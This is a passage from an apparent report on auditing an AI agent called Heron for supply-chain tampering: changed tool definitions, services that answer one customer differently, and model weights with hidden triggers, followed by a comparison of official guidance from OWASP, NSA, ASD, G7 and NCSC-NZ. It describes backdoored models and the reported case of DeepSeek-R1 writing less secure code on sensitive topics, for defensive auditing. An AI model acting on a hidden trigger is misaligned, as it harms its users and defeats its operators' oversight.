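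The firm should therefore audit from Heron's own account and network, using records of real work as well as test tasks. This audit shows what Heron received. To find out whether other customers received the same thing, the firm also needs their records or a public transparency log.

Tool definitions are the easiest content to compare, because two customers with the same access should get the same list at the same moment under the July 2026 version of MCP. They can exchange hashes of the list without revealing anything about their work. Answers from a documentation service are harder to compare because customers ask different questions, and those questions may reveal what they are building. If the service returns whole pages, customers could exchange hashes of the pages and keep their queries private. They would also need to record when they fetched each page, since the hashes may differ only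 because the page was updated between fetches.

### What the weights can hide

An audit for changes can't find a problem that was there from the beginning. If training gave Heron's model a behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, the model had it in March and still has it in November. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from several other countries, describes models that behave normally until a hidden trigger activates a different behaviour, and notes that such modifications can be hard to detect.

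Testing has the same limits here as with a dishonest service. If the condition occurs in one of every million ordinary inputs, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 tests on ordinary inputs will all miss it. If it never occurs in ordinary inputs, those tests will always miss it.

Testers are more likely to find a conditional behaviour when they can guess what triggers it. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more insecure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, and it found this because its researchers chose to test those topics. Such behaviour matters to users even if nobody planted it. Even a correct guess may take many tests to confirm. Suppose a model writes insecure code in 20% of its ordinary answers and 30% of its answers when a certain topic comes up. A tester would need about 290 answers with the topic and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference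 at the usual 5% significance level.

The New Zealand agency's guidance recommends getting models from trusted sources and continuously monitoring how the models perform. A developer's signature can confirm where a model came from, but not what it learned.

If Heron does something strange, the firm can disconnect the agent and use the saved records to give the same weights the exact text that came before the action. If the action recurs and nothing in the text explains it, the weights become a more likely cause. Running the same text through another developer's model gives a rough comparison, but two models can differ for many harmless reasons, so this is more useful for investigating a known incident than for finding an unknown one. Strict limits on Heron's tools reduce the damage whether the cause is in the weights or in the text.

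### What official guidance recommends

Official advice from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees on keeping inventories and logs. It is less specific about what an operator should do after a change to something already approved.

OWASP lists supply chain vulnerabilities among ten major risks for agents, and its announcement (OWASP, 2025) notes how easily attackers could poison the components that agents load while running. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)*, Shah summarises remedies that include signed manifests, curated registries, pinned versions and a way to shut components off quickly. OWASP also published a guide to using other companies' MCP servers. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* reduces the guide to three principles: understand what a server is allowed to do, restrict and validate its behaviour, and keep monitoring it.

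The most detailed guidance on inventories comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which published voluntary minimum contents for an AI bill of materials in May. The bill should give a hash for each model and dataset. It lists outside services only when describing how data moves through the system, and it has no separate entries for prompts, skills or tool definitions. Heron's bill of materials could therefore contain every item on the G7 list and still not help anyone notice a changed tool definition. The group acknowledges that a bill of materials isn't enough by itself and has to feed into other security tools.

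In July, CISA and partner agencies updated the minimum contents of a software bill of materials, an inventory of software components. The new version applies to AI software and to software that runs as an online service, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

| Guidance | Inventory | Logging and monitoring | Renewed review |
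|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Third-party components, and a list of permitted tools and versions | Which tools the agent used and what it retrieved | Regular checks that permitted tools and versions are still secure |
| NSA | Every MCP agent and tool, with its version and patch history | The exact inputs to each call and, where feasible, a hash of the result | Periodic network scans to find new or modified servers |
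| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Models, datasets, software and hardware | Not the purpose of the document | A new version number and date when the bill changes |
| NCSC-NZ | Bills of materials for AI and other software | Continuous monitoring of the model's performance | Initial and ongoing assessments |

NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10*. Cycode, which sells software security products, also says auditors are starting to ask companies for records of their agents' activity and lists of their tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance refers readers to NIST's more general frameworks for secure software development and network security.

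The NSA warns that changes to an approved MCP server often take effect without a new approval, but its recommendations don't include pinning tool definitions or approving them again when they change.

The Australian guidance comes closer, because it recommends regular checks of permitted versions, comparisons with a baseline of normal behaviour and a way to return to an earlier version. But a remote service can change its answers without changing its version number. In July, the same agency issued a shorter list of recommendations, reproduced in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, that mentions validating tools and dependencies only "before deployment".

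The Australian, NSA and G7 documents also don't recommend that operators check whether a service gives other customers the same answers. The Australian guidance does recommend checking important outputs against several sources, which could expose a false answer but wouldn't show that the service had singled out one customer.

Contracts could fill part of the gap. The New Zealand agency recommends including security requirements in agreements with suppliers. The firm could ask the owner of Heron's tool server to announce changes in advance and keep old definitions available for comparison. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get this, but it can still prefer suppliers that already publish their old definitions.
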